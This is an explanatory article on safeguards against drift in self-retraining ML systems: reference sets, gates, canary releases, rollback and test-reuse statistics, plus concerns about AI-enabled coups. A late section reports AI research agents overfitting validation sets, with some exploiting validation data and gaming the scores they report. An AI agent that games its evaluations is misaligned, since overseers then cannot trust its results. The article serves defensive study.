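# Human-verified reference sets, staged releases and automatic rollback as safeguards against drift in self-maintaining AI systems

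## What are reference sets, staged releases and rollback meant to prevent?

Engineers use reference sets, staged releases and rollback to safeguard machine-learning systems that keep changing after they enter service. Most of such a system's behaviour comes from a model, a large collection of numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes this behaviour line by line, so engineers cannot check it by reading the code. Alenezi (2026) points out in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* that the behaviour depends on code, data and model together. It can get worse even when none of these has changed, because the world no longer matches the data on which the model was trained.

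When ordinary software fails, it usually crashes or shows an error message. Machine-learning systems fail silently, as MLSysBook's online textbook chapter *ML Operations* puts it. They keep producing answers in the usual format and at the usual speed, but a growing share of those answers is wrong. Drift here means any such decline in how well a system does its task, whether the cause lies in the system or in the world, although much of the technical literature uses the word only for changes in the world. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, and a self-maintaining system does this automatically. This is fast and cheap, but a bad update can reach every place where the system works before anyone has looked at it.

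The example used throughout is invented, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. A force runs a network of road checkpoints. Cameras photograph each vehicle, a model classifies it by type, and other software uses that classification to choose which vehicles to stop. The system retrains itself every week on recent photographs and is right about 90% of the time. A few people have collected 2,000 photographs, looked at each one and recorded the correct vehicle type.

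Those 2,000 photographs are the reference set, a collection of examples whose correct answers people have verified. They are used to test every version of the system and never to train it. The people who choose, verify and guard the examples are the curators. A reference set is frozen if it stays the same from one version of the system to the next, so that a change in score reflects a change in the system. Engineers have other names for much the same thing, such as Alenezi's "golden set".

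### One update from start to finish

During the week, new photographs arrive from the checkpoints with labels from an automatic source, such as vehicle registers, because the curators could not check them all. On the scheduled day, the training program uses them to produce a proposed new version, called the candidate. The version currently in use is called the incumbent.

The candidate must first pass the gate, the rule that accepts or rejects it based on its test results. In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues published *The ML Test Score*, a list of 28 tests drawn from practice at Google. It calls for an automated system that must "bless" or "veto" each model before it affects real traffic. At the checkpoints, this means running the candidate on all 2,000 photographs. The incumbent gets about 1,800 right. A candidate that gets 1,700 right is clearly worse, but one that gets 1,790 may be slightly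 worse or just unlucky, because sampling error limits how small a loss 2,000 photographs can reveal.

Alenezi puts the gate in formal terms. Each measure of quality (accuracy, but also speed, cost or the gap in accuracy between groups) has its threshold, and the acceptance region contains every version of the system that meets all of them on the reference set. A gate that judges from a finite sample will sometimes get this wrong. It is statistically sound at level δ if, for any version c,

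Pr[gate accepts c | c lies outside the acceptance region] ≤ δ.

With δ set to 0.05, a candidate that should fail passes at most one time in twenty. This guarantee holds only for the kind of photograph that the reference set represents.

A candidate that passes goes into shadow testing. It receives the same live photographs as the incumbent, and software logs its answers, but only the incumbent's answers affect which vehicles the force stops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on systems that learn by trial and reward, puts this step after offline tests, simulator stress tests and replay in a digital copy of the installation. At the checkpoint, the shadow log would show how often the two versions disagree, but not which is right, because nobody has verified the live photographs.

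The next stage is canary deployment, in which the candidate takes over a small share of the real work before the rest. This limits the damage a faulty candidate can do. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google releases software, gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. Similarly, if a candidate at one checkpoint in twenty is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, the accuracy of the whole network falls only to 89%, assuming the checkpoints are equally busy. Because such a small change in the total is easy to miss, Google's engineers compare the canary with the unchanged part of the service, which they call the control, instead of relying on the total.

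If the candidate performs well in the canary release, it goes to every checkpoint and becomes the incumbent. Monitoring continues, and a bad enough reading triggers rollback, the return to an earlier version that the operators believe to be good. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a similar cycle in daily use. Uber runs thousands of models and retrains many of them daily or weekly. New versions start on a small slice of traffic, and the platform reverts to the last known good version if error rates, response times or processor load cross their limits. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, add a pause after the rollback, during which the system may not simply retrain. Without the pause, the next candidate could be trained on the same bad data that spoiled the last one.

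### Three ways of getting worse

A decline can begin in the system, in the world or in the measuring stick, and the safeguards are very unequal against them.

When the system changes for the worse, the cause may be a bug, a batch of photographs with wrong labels or a training run that went badly. A gate with a frozen reference set suits this case because only the system has changed. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, distinguishes sudden declines from slow ones. Comparing a candidate with the previous version catches a sudden drop but can miss a slow one. A checkpoint system that loses half a percentage point a week looks much like its predecessor each week, yet falls from 90% to 80% in twenty weeks. This is called creep, a large loss built up from many accepted updates, each only slightly worse than the last. To catch it, Google also holds every version to a fixed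 threshold. Some faults never show in a test on stored photographs. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on new code which the live servers do not yet have. A canary release exposes this fault, and rollback restores the previous version.

The world can also change, and Sadeghian and colleagues sort these changes by which probability shifts, where X is the photograph and Y is the correct answer. If lorries crowd the roads at harvest time, the mix of correct answers, P(Y), shifts. When snow covers the roofs, the photographs, P(X), look different, but the link between photograph and answer stays the same. And if the police sell their old cars to the public, a photograph that used to call for the answer "police" now calls for "civilian", so P(Y | X) has changed. In all three cases the incumbent model still scores 90% on the frozen reference set, because neither has changed,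 but its accuracy on the road falls. Only measurements on live work can show the loss. The fix is usually retraining, with shadow testing and a canary to try the new version on current traffic. Rollback seldom helps, because an earlier version was trained on older data.

Mud on a camera lens changes the photographs and raises errors, much as a change in real traffic does, and Sadeghian and colleagues note that a detector which tracks only the error rate may not tell the two apart. Retraining is the right response to new vehicles, but retraining on muddy photographs fits the model to the mud. They wanted a canary and a rollback for this situation, though their own experiments show that such caution can worsen results. They ran their method on 13 streams of data, eight of them real and five made by adding artificial disturbances to the real ones. Their score counted correct predictions and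 subtracted penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for one retraining equaled that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary and rollback improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. With a retraining penalty that low, holding back a good update can easily lower the score more than letting through a bad one. However, the experiments weighted every error equally, which suits a forecast of electricity demand better than a decision to stop a car at gunpoint.

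The reference set can also become unreliable while the system stays the same. Curators may have recorded wrong answers, the photographs may be out of date, or someone may have altered the set. Google tells its engineers to update the validation dataset when it departs from live data and to hold the model to the same threshold afterwards. Alenezi defines a healthy system as one in which the version in service satisfies the specification for time t at every time t, and the specification must also be updated as the world changes. Such updates conflict with the reason for freezing the set. Suppose the curators replace half of their photographs and the score drops from 90% to 87%. The system may have declined, or the new photographs may simply be harder. Running both the current version and the candidate on the new set makes their scores comparable with each other, but not with last year's scores.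 If candidates keep passing the reference test and then performing poorly in live testing, the set may be at fault, but repairing it takes people who know the correct answers.

### Why the number of people matters

How many such people a system needs would be a question for a company's payroll department if the system sorted parcels. It becomes political when the system carries weapons or decides whom the police stop. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on others: soldiers, civil servants, a workforce. Sufficiently advanced AI, far beyond what existed when the report came out, could remove that dependence. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or slow down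 unlawful orders. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has voiced a similar fear. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without any other human's cooperation. (Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that suits it.)

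These arguments are mostly about the people who carry out orders, but automated force (weapons, surveillance and policing systems that act with few or no human operators) also needs maintenance. If the checkpoints stay at 90% only because several hundred engineers maintain them, their commander depends on those engineers, who can resign, stall, leak or refuse. The commander has to keep only five people loyal if five curators and a self-running update cycle can do the same work.

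Those who think the safeguards suffice can point to how much of the cycle is already automated. Uber's platform runs over 20,000 training jobs a month, and every deployment gets gradual release and automatic rollback by default, without extra work from the team that owns the model. Google reports that most of its incidents follow a push of new software or a new configuration. Operators choose when to make these changes, and the gate and the canary cover them. A system can also return to last week's version when no one understands what is wrong with this week's, so the force needs fewer people who can diagnose faults. People must still supply the right answers, but the work required looks small. At a minute per photograph, one person could verify the whole reference set in about 33 hours, and a sound gate would then use those answers to check every later candidate.

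The opposing case rests on what engineers do in practice. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed people who run machine-learning systems and found that, even where retraining was automatic, engineers read the test results themselves and supervised each promotion by hand. They also kept changing their test data to follow live traffic and to cover groups of cases on which the model did badly. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the same study, reports that higher-stakes applications such as autonomous vehicles had separate teams for this work. Automatic rollback also needs a reliable signal that quality has fallen, and *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) observes that a typical deployment often has no such signal readily available. A broken web service returns errors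 within seconds, but a checkpoint that lets the wrong van through produces no error and gives the driver no reason to complain. Response times and processor load, two of the triggers that Uber names, look normal too. Uber's defaults are also supported by engineers who help other teams write tests and connect monitoring, and even at Google, Breck and colleagues found that no test on their list was used by more than 80% of the several dozen teams they surveyed. If these practices reflect a real need, automation has moved the engineers' work from repairing models to maintaining the measurements. A force that dismissed its engineers would then keep seeing 90% on its reference set for some time after performance on the road had fallen below that figure.

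## How many verified examples are needed, and how often can they be reused?

The 2,000 photographs in the checkpoint example are a sample of all the vehicles that the cameras might see, and a different 2,000 would have given a slightly different score. Statisticians measure this variation by the standard error. For a model with true accuracy p, tested on n independent examples, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/2,000) ≈ 0.0067,

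or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the truth, so a score of 90% fits a true accuracy anywhere from 88.7% to 91.3%. Halving the error takes four times as many photographs.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent. If the curators took all their photographs at one checkpoint on one sunny morning, the pictures would share the same light and camera, and some lorries might appear several times. The set would then hold less information than the same number of independent photographs.

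Comparing two versions of a system is easier than measuring either one if both are tested on the same photographs. If each version were tested on a separate set of 2,000, the two sampling errors would combine into a standard error of 0.95 points for the difference. A shared set reduces this error because most photographs are easy for both versions or hard for both, and only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison.

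Suppose the incumbent gets 1,800 photographs right and the candidate 1,790. If they differ on 60 photographs, the incumbent is right on 35 of those and the candidate on 25. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that bad for the candidate about one time in eight. If they differ on only 20, the split is 15 to 5, and one at least that bad would occur about one time in fifty. The same ten-photograph loss is therefore weak evidence that the candidate is worse in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses paired tests of this kind for machine-learning competitions, because rival entries tend to fail on the same examples.

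Confirming that an error is rare takes a far larger set. Suppose the commander wants to know that the system mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle less than once in 1,000 buses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing n buses without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. So it takes about 3,000 buses without a mistake to claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, and a single mistake raises the number to about 4,700. If buses make up 1% of traffic, the reference set contains about 20 of them, and even a perfect record on those rules out only error rates above 14%. The curators could photograph more buses, but they would also have to collect extra examples for every other mistake that matters.

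A good overall score can therefore hide a serious local failure. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes an AI agent choosing between two scientific models whose overall scores were too close to tell apart. The model with the slightly higher score failed badly in protected boreal regions, while the other preserved them. Srinivasan's remedy is to have a separate program, instead of the agent, check each region and make the final decision. For the checkpoints, the equivalent would be a minimum score for each vehicle type, with enough photographs of each type to measure it.

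### From one test to thirty-two

A gate that runs unattended needs a guarantee that also covers unlucky samples. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that provides one. Each time a developer submits a new model, ease.ml/ci tests it and passes or fails it. The user chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable gap between measured and true accuracy, and a failure probability δ, the chance that the gap exceeds ε. The reliability is 1 − δ.

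The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any n independent measurements between 0 and 1:

Pr[measured accuracy − true accuracy > ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

For a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), ln(1/δ) is 9.21. Dividing by 2ε², or 0.0002, gives about 46,000 labelled examples for one test of one model. With only 2,000 photographs, the tolerance at the same reliability is 4.8 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate because it holds whatever the model's accuracy is. If the engineers knew in advance that accuracy was close to 90%, they could use the standard error instead and would need about 12,000 examples.

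Suppose the same set must test 32 models, and the developer sees none of the results until the end. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the 32 measurements goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Allowing each test a failure probability of δ/32 therefore keeps the total within δ. The number of examples needed depends on δ only through a logarithm, so it rises only to about 63,000.

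That calculation does not hold if the developer learns each verdict before building the next model, because the list of models is then not fixed before testing begins. Renggli and colleagues handle this case by counting every model that the developer could possibly submit. If the developer follows a fixed rule, as a computer program does once its random seed is set, the first model is settled before anyone opens the test set. The second depends only on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second models. The third depends on two verdicts, so there are four possible third models. After H verdicts there are 2^H possible histories, or about 4.3 billion for H = 32.

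The developer will build only 32 of these models. Which 32 depends on the test set, but the complete collection does not. If the measurement is accurate for every model in the collection, it is also accurate for the ones that the developer actually submits. The union bound now has to cover 2^H cases instead of H:

n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

With 32 tests and a one-point tolerance, this gives about 157,000 examples. Relaxing the tolerance to five points divides the requirement by 25, to 6,279.

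The logarithm reduces 4.3 billion histories to a term of about 22, but that term grows in proportion to the number of tests. Each further revealed verdict requires another 3,466 examples at a one-point tolerance, or 139 at five points. Revealing more than a verdict requires even more examples. If the gate reported how many of the 2,000 photographs the candidate got right, each test would have 2,001 possible outcomes instead of two and, by the same argument, would require eleven times as many examples. Reusing one set still takes far fewer examples than collecting a new one for every model, which would take about 2 million for 32 tests.

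All these figures are for checking one model's accuracy against a fixed standard. The checkpoint gate must also test whether the candidate is better than the incumbent. The basic method measures each model's accuracy to within half the tolerance, which roughly quadruples the number of verified examples needed. The table gives the basic method's figures for 32 tests at 0.9999 reliability.

| Tolerance | One model's accuracy, verdicts hidden | One model's accuracy, verdicts revealed | Candidate against incumbent, verdicts hidden | Candidate against incumbent, verdicts revealed |
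| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 2.5 points | 10,141 | 25,113 | 42,782 | 102,670 |
| 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

In a self-maintaining system, a verdict can count as revealed even if no person reads it, because if each week's training starts from the last accepted version, every verdict shapes the next candidate. If the program instead trained from scratch each week and ignored earlier verdicts, its candidates would be fixed in advance, and the smaller figures for one model's accuracy would apply.

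ease.ml/ci also keeps count of the tests. When the agreed number has run out, an alarm asks the user for a new test set, and the developer can have the old one to help build future models. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends the same practice for a series of benchmark contests.

A third mode reveals failures but requires a new reference set as soon as a model passes. While a set is in use, every earlier model tested on it must have failed, so the union bound covers only H cases and the set needs the same number of examples as when verdicts are hidden. This suits a developer trying many ideas in search of one large improvement, but a checkpoint system whose weekly updates usually pass would need a new reference set almost every week.

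### Fewer labels when versions are similar

Renggli and colleagues regard 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 tests as practical for many users, assuming a label takes two seconds. The larger figures in the table far exceed that, so the researchers looked for ways to use fewer labels for the conditions users most often want to test.

Fewer examples are needed when successive versions are similar, because a photograph on which both give the same answer adds nothing to the difference between their scores. If no more than 10% of answers change, this difference varies much less from sample to sample than Hoeffding's inequality allows for, and Bennett's inequality uses the lower variance to give a tighter bound. Comparing two versions at a one-point tolerance then takes 29,000 photographs with hidden verdicts and 67,000 with revealed ones, about a tenth of the figures in the table.

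Engineers also don't need labels to find where two versions disagree. They can run both on a large pool of unlabelled photographs and ask people to label only those on which the answers differ. With 10% disagreement, each new version needs 2,188 labels. Together, the two savings can cut the labelling by a factor of up to a hundred. However, 2,188 labels are enough for only a single test, and allowing for 32 revealed verdicts raises the number to about 6,800. Even 2,188 is more than the whole reference set in the checkpoint example.

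One trial used eight successive models from a 2019 contest in recognising emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality required 44,268 examples for a tolerance of two percentage points, but the contest had only 5,509. These were enough once the system took into account that no two submissions differed on more than 10% of answers. The system ended with the seventh model in place, in line with the test scores, although the developer would have wanted the eighth.

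Testing an update takes fewer labels only if the update changes few answers and the source of photographs is stable. When snow arrives or the police change their cars, a useful update may change far more than 10% of the answers, so more labels are needed when a new version is most urgent.

### How a test set wears out, and three defences

Adaptive reuse means testing a series of candidates on the same reference set, with earlier results influencing later candidates. This can cause overfitting, in which a candidate matches accidental features of the examples and scores better on them than it would on new ones.

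In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin toss. Half the records were used for training and half as a holdout (test set). Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, kept the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half, and predicted each label by a vote among them. The result scored over 63% on the holdout, although no method can predict coin tosses better than chance. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the numbers, it was no longer an independent test.

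Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits how much each answer reveals about the holdout data. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before it stops answering questions. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout reported the accuracy correctly to within its threshold of four points. In a second experiment, where 20 of the numbers carried some information, the analyst still found a good model.

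The theorem's guarantee requires far more data than the experiments used. For 32 questions, a five-point tolerance, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires a holdout of nearly 5 million examples. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments than their proof requires. The method also suits the checkpoints poorly, because their training labels come from vehicle registers and their reference labels come from people. Scores on the two sets may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and each large difference would use up some of the budget.

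Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions on platforms such as Kaggle, where contestants submit answers repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores. They showed how a contestant could cheat the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The contestant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them. Each list kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. After k submissions on n examples, the leaderboard score can exceed the true accuracy by an amount that grows like √(k/n). In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the final list scored well on those labels but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

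The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a contestant can't tell a near miss from a much worse result. Its worst-case error grows only like (log k/n)^(1/3), and the simulated attack inflated scores only slightly. When Blum and Hardt recomputed a real Kaggle leaderboard from 1,785 submissions, the ranking hardly changed, which suggests that honest contestants would lose little.

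*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one contestant holds several accounts, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several maintenance programs, each with its own Ladder on the same photographs, would have the same problem. The Ladder also accepts only improved scores, so a retrained checkpoint model that handled new traffic better but scored the same on the frozen photographs would never pass. A gate that accepts equal or slightly worse scores avoids this, but small declines could add up over successive updates.

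*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for medical software, where test sets are small. Several of the researchers were at the US Food and Drug Administration. Their gate reveals only whether it approves a candidate, and it is designed to keep the chance of ever approving an unacceptable one below a fixed error budget, 10% in their simulations. The simplest method divides that budget equally among all the tests that could arise. By the same branching argument as before, a sequence of 15 updates has 32,767 possible tests, so each gets about 0.0003%. A gate this strict rejects many good candidates.

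Recycling the budget makes the gate less strict without weakening the guarantee. If a candidate deserved its approval, approving it was not an error, so its share of the budget can pass to later tests. If it did not deserve approval, the guarantee has already failed, and further mistakes make no difference to it. Feng and colleagues added two refinements. One accounts for the similarity between successive candidates, which makes their tests partly redundant. In the other, developers write down in advance how they expect to update the model, and the closer they keep to that plan, the less the gate has to correct for adaptation.

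The first simulation modelled a developer trying to overfit. The starting model was already the best possible, so each of the 50 proposed changes made it worse, and the test set had only 100 cases. A naive gate that gave every test the full 10% error allowance approved at least one bad change in 75% of runs. By the end, the measured AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, had risen by at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected gates all kept the error rate at 10%.

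In the second simulation, the developer retrained honestly on a growing supply of data, with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests. Dividing the budget equally led to two approved updates on average. Recycling alone raised this to 4.5, and the two refinements raised it to 5 and 5.5. The model in place at the end had an AUC of 0.80 under the best method and 0.75 under equal division. The methods ranked in the same order, but with smaller gaps, when the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure from intensive-care records, with 500 admissions as the test set. An overcautious gate is therefore also harmful, because it keeps a worse model in service.

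### Why people overfitted less than the theory allows

The worst-case theory is discouraging for the checkpoint force. Suppose its gate reveals one verdict a week for a year, and the curators accept 95% reliability instead of 99.99%. With 52 verdicts and 2,000 photographs, the formula gives a tolerance of 9.9 points, so a system that scored 90% on the reference set might be right only about 80% of the time on new photographs of the same kind.

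Machine-learning contests suggest that people seldom come near this limit. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits its test data into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout, and a private part, which stays hidden and decides the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would have been well above their private ones.

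In most competitions the two scores agreed closely, even with as many as 35,000 submissions. The top tenth of entries, which were most likely to overfit the public part, showed gaps of about one percentage point in some competitions. Statistical tests detected more deviation than chance alone would produce, so Roelofs and colleagues claim only that overfitting was small, not that it was absent. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports similar evidence from new test images, collected for two heavily used benchmarks by following the original procedures. Every model scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets carried over in full, which would be unlikely if the models had merely adapted to the old images.

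Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason in 2015. Researchers who ask only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. The random-voting attack works because the attacker, unlike people building ordinary models, uses all the information in the scores.

This record is only partly reassuring for the checkpoint force, because its situation is much like those of the Kaggle competitions that were exceptions. Large gaps between the scores occurred in competitions with a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, in one whose public and private test sets came from different kinds of data, and in one whose roughly 4,000 examples came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, five times as many as the checkpoint curators have. They also suspect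 that a mismatch between test data and new data is a more pressing danger than reuse.

### Do automated research agents overfit more?

An AI research agent, a language model that writes code, trains models and reads the results, can keep trying candidates around the clock, while a Kaggle contestant might submit a few entries a day. Simpler automated searches for good training settings were already common, and overfitting was a real but limited problem in them. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), about 60% of such searches showed no sign that tuning had made results on new data worse.

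*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a gated maintenance system. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. They could train models as they liked but had no direct access to the validation examples used to compare them. For each model submitted, some agents received a score and others only a single bit indicating whether it beat the best so far. The agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well as those with full scores.

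Because successes are rare, one-bit feedback also gives a tighter guarantee than the one from the 2^H argument. For the seventh improvement in a run of 50 tests, there are about 14 million possible histories, compared with 2^50 possible sequences of 50 verdicts. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed tolerance at 95% confidence is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 2,000 photographs, the same formula gives 3.8 and 7.4 points.

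Bertran and colleagues then tested how much the agents' successful strategies depended on the validation data. They had a language model compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text), then gave the prompt to a new agent that had only the training data. Even with 32 tokens, the new agents largely matched the original results. A prompt that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples, so most of the improvement must have come from choices that would work on other data too.

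The result changed when the agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points in the search where an agent reached a new best, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on a separate holdout. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt, so this procedure could serve as a test for cheating. It flagged every case of exploitation and cleared 91% of the honest cases. Since access and instructions changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

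If the set is small enough, an agent can also overfit without seeing the data or being told to cheat. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32 of them. It could test each method on results from six models, but it saw only the resulting error. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six models for validation and one for the final test, the experiment is weak evidence of how quickly an agent would overfit to a set of thousands.

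Researchers disagree about whether the number of attempts is the main cause. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that agents in MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, often choose models whose validation scores overstate their results on hidden test data. It attributes this to agents gaming the scores they report and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner, and it expects overfitting to grow as searches get longer. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured a similar gap between the model an agent picked and the best one it had produced. It hypothesizes that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among the candidates, because their scores are then hard to compare, and not with the number of submissions, but it did not test this. If the hypothesis is right, a fixed reference set would remove much of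 the problem, since every candidate would be scored on the same examples.

In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, agents overfit badly when the reference set is tiny or when they have both the means and the instructions to exploit it. The evidence does not show that they overfit more than people do when they work through a narrow gate backed by thousands of examples. In theory, the number of examples needed grows with the number of tests, not with the time elapsed. With one revealed verdict a week, a year of updates needs about 9,000 examples at a five-point tolerance and 0.9999 reliability. If an agent tried 50 candidates a week on the reference set and submitted the best, it would run 2,600 tests in a year, and the worst-case requirement would be about 362,000 examples. The curators can avoid most of that increase by giving the agent a separate set of verified photographs for its search, perhaps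 a retired reference set, and letting it bring one candidate a week to the gate.

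## Can a series of approved updates still make a system worse?

Suppose the checkpoint gate passes any candidate that scores no more than half a percentage point below the incumbent. On 2,000 photographs, that means at most ten fewer correct answers. The gate allows this loss because a model retrained on this month's traffic may do slightly worse on old photographs and still do better on the road. But each candidate that passes becomes the incumbent for the next comparison. A year of weekly updates could therefore lower the score by 52 × 0.5 = 26 points, from 90% to 64%, even though every candidate passed its test.

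A loss of 26 points would require every update to use the whole tolerance. If updates were slightly better as often as they were slightly worse, the gains would cancel most of the losses, so creep needs a cause that keeps making updates worse week after week. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe several such causes. Developers may simplify a model or drop some inputs to make it cheaper, they may repeatedly overfit to the training data, or the training data may not represent future patients. At the checkpoints, a vehicle register that grew less accurate every month could have the same effect.

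Sampling error can make the loss larger than 26 points. If the candidate and the incumbent disagree on 60 of the 2,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.39 points, and a candidate that is really one point worse still passes about one time in ten.

A non-inferiority test is stricter because it rejects a candidate unless there is evidence that it isn't much worse than the incumbent. With a margin of half a point, a candidate passes only if a version half a point worse than the incumbent would have less than a 5% chance of scoring as well. With 60 disagreements, the candidate has to get about three more photographs right than the incumbent, and an equally good candidate passes only about one time in three. Yet this test limits the loss from each update, not the total. If every version is better than the one before, the last must be better than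 the first, but if each can be up to half a point worse, two updates can lose a full point.

Drug researchers knew of this problem before software developers did, and they call it bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. A slightly worse drug may be acceptable if it is cheaper or has milder side effects. But if the next trial uses that drug as its comparator, the permitted losses add up. Feng and colleagues consider the risk greater for software, because a manufacturer can change a program far more quickly and easily than a drug.

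### Which earlier version should a candidate have to match?

Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms. That year it proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under a protocol agreed in advance. In a 2021 paper in *Biometrics*, Jean Feng and colleagues treated such a protocol as an automatic gate for updates and simulated several designs. Feng also led the 2022 study of recycled error budgets.

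The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A candidate is acceptable relative to an earlier version if it is no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved before it.

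Three of the policies offer no guarantee about errors. One approves everything, one compares each candidate only with the latest approved version, and one compares it only with the first. Two others compare each candidate with every approved version, starting from the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Because a candidate must pass every comparison, adding comparisons does not make a bad candidate more likely to be approved.

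The simpler of these two policies limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps to 0.2. The other also raises its error allowance whenever a candidate proves better than the last benchmark. The sixth policy never updates. The table shows average sensitivity over 50 simulated runs per setting. Specificity was similar, except when training data grew.

| Policy | Worsening candidates, at the end | Rising and falling candidates, at the end | Growing training data, average over the run | Large improvements, average over the run |
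| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything | not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| The same, earning extra allowance | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

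The first test was designed to produce creep. Each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that worsened alternated between candidates, so both declined over the 200 steps. The policy that compared candidates only with the latest version approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Comparing candidates with every approved version allowed about one update and kept sensitivity near 0.78. Comparing them with the first version alone worked equally well in this test.

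The policy worked badly in the second test, in which candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. It approved about 42 updates, with an average of 6.3 bad approvals in the worst window. Once the system had improved well beyond its first version, a candidate could lose much of the gain and still pass. A fixed threshold, which Google recommends as a guard against slow declines, has the same weakness. A threshold of 88%, for example, would still let the checkpoint system lose six points after climbing to 94%.

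With a frozen reference set, comparing a candidate with every approved version takes almost no extra work, because the earlier versions' answers are already saved. If the curators use a single overall score, the rule means that a candidate can score no more than half a point below the best score so far. After a year of updates, the system could then be at most half a point below its best score on those 2,000 photographs, instead of 26 points below where it started.

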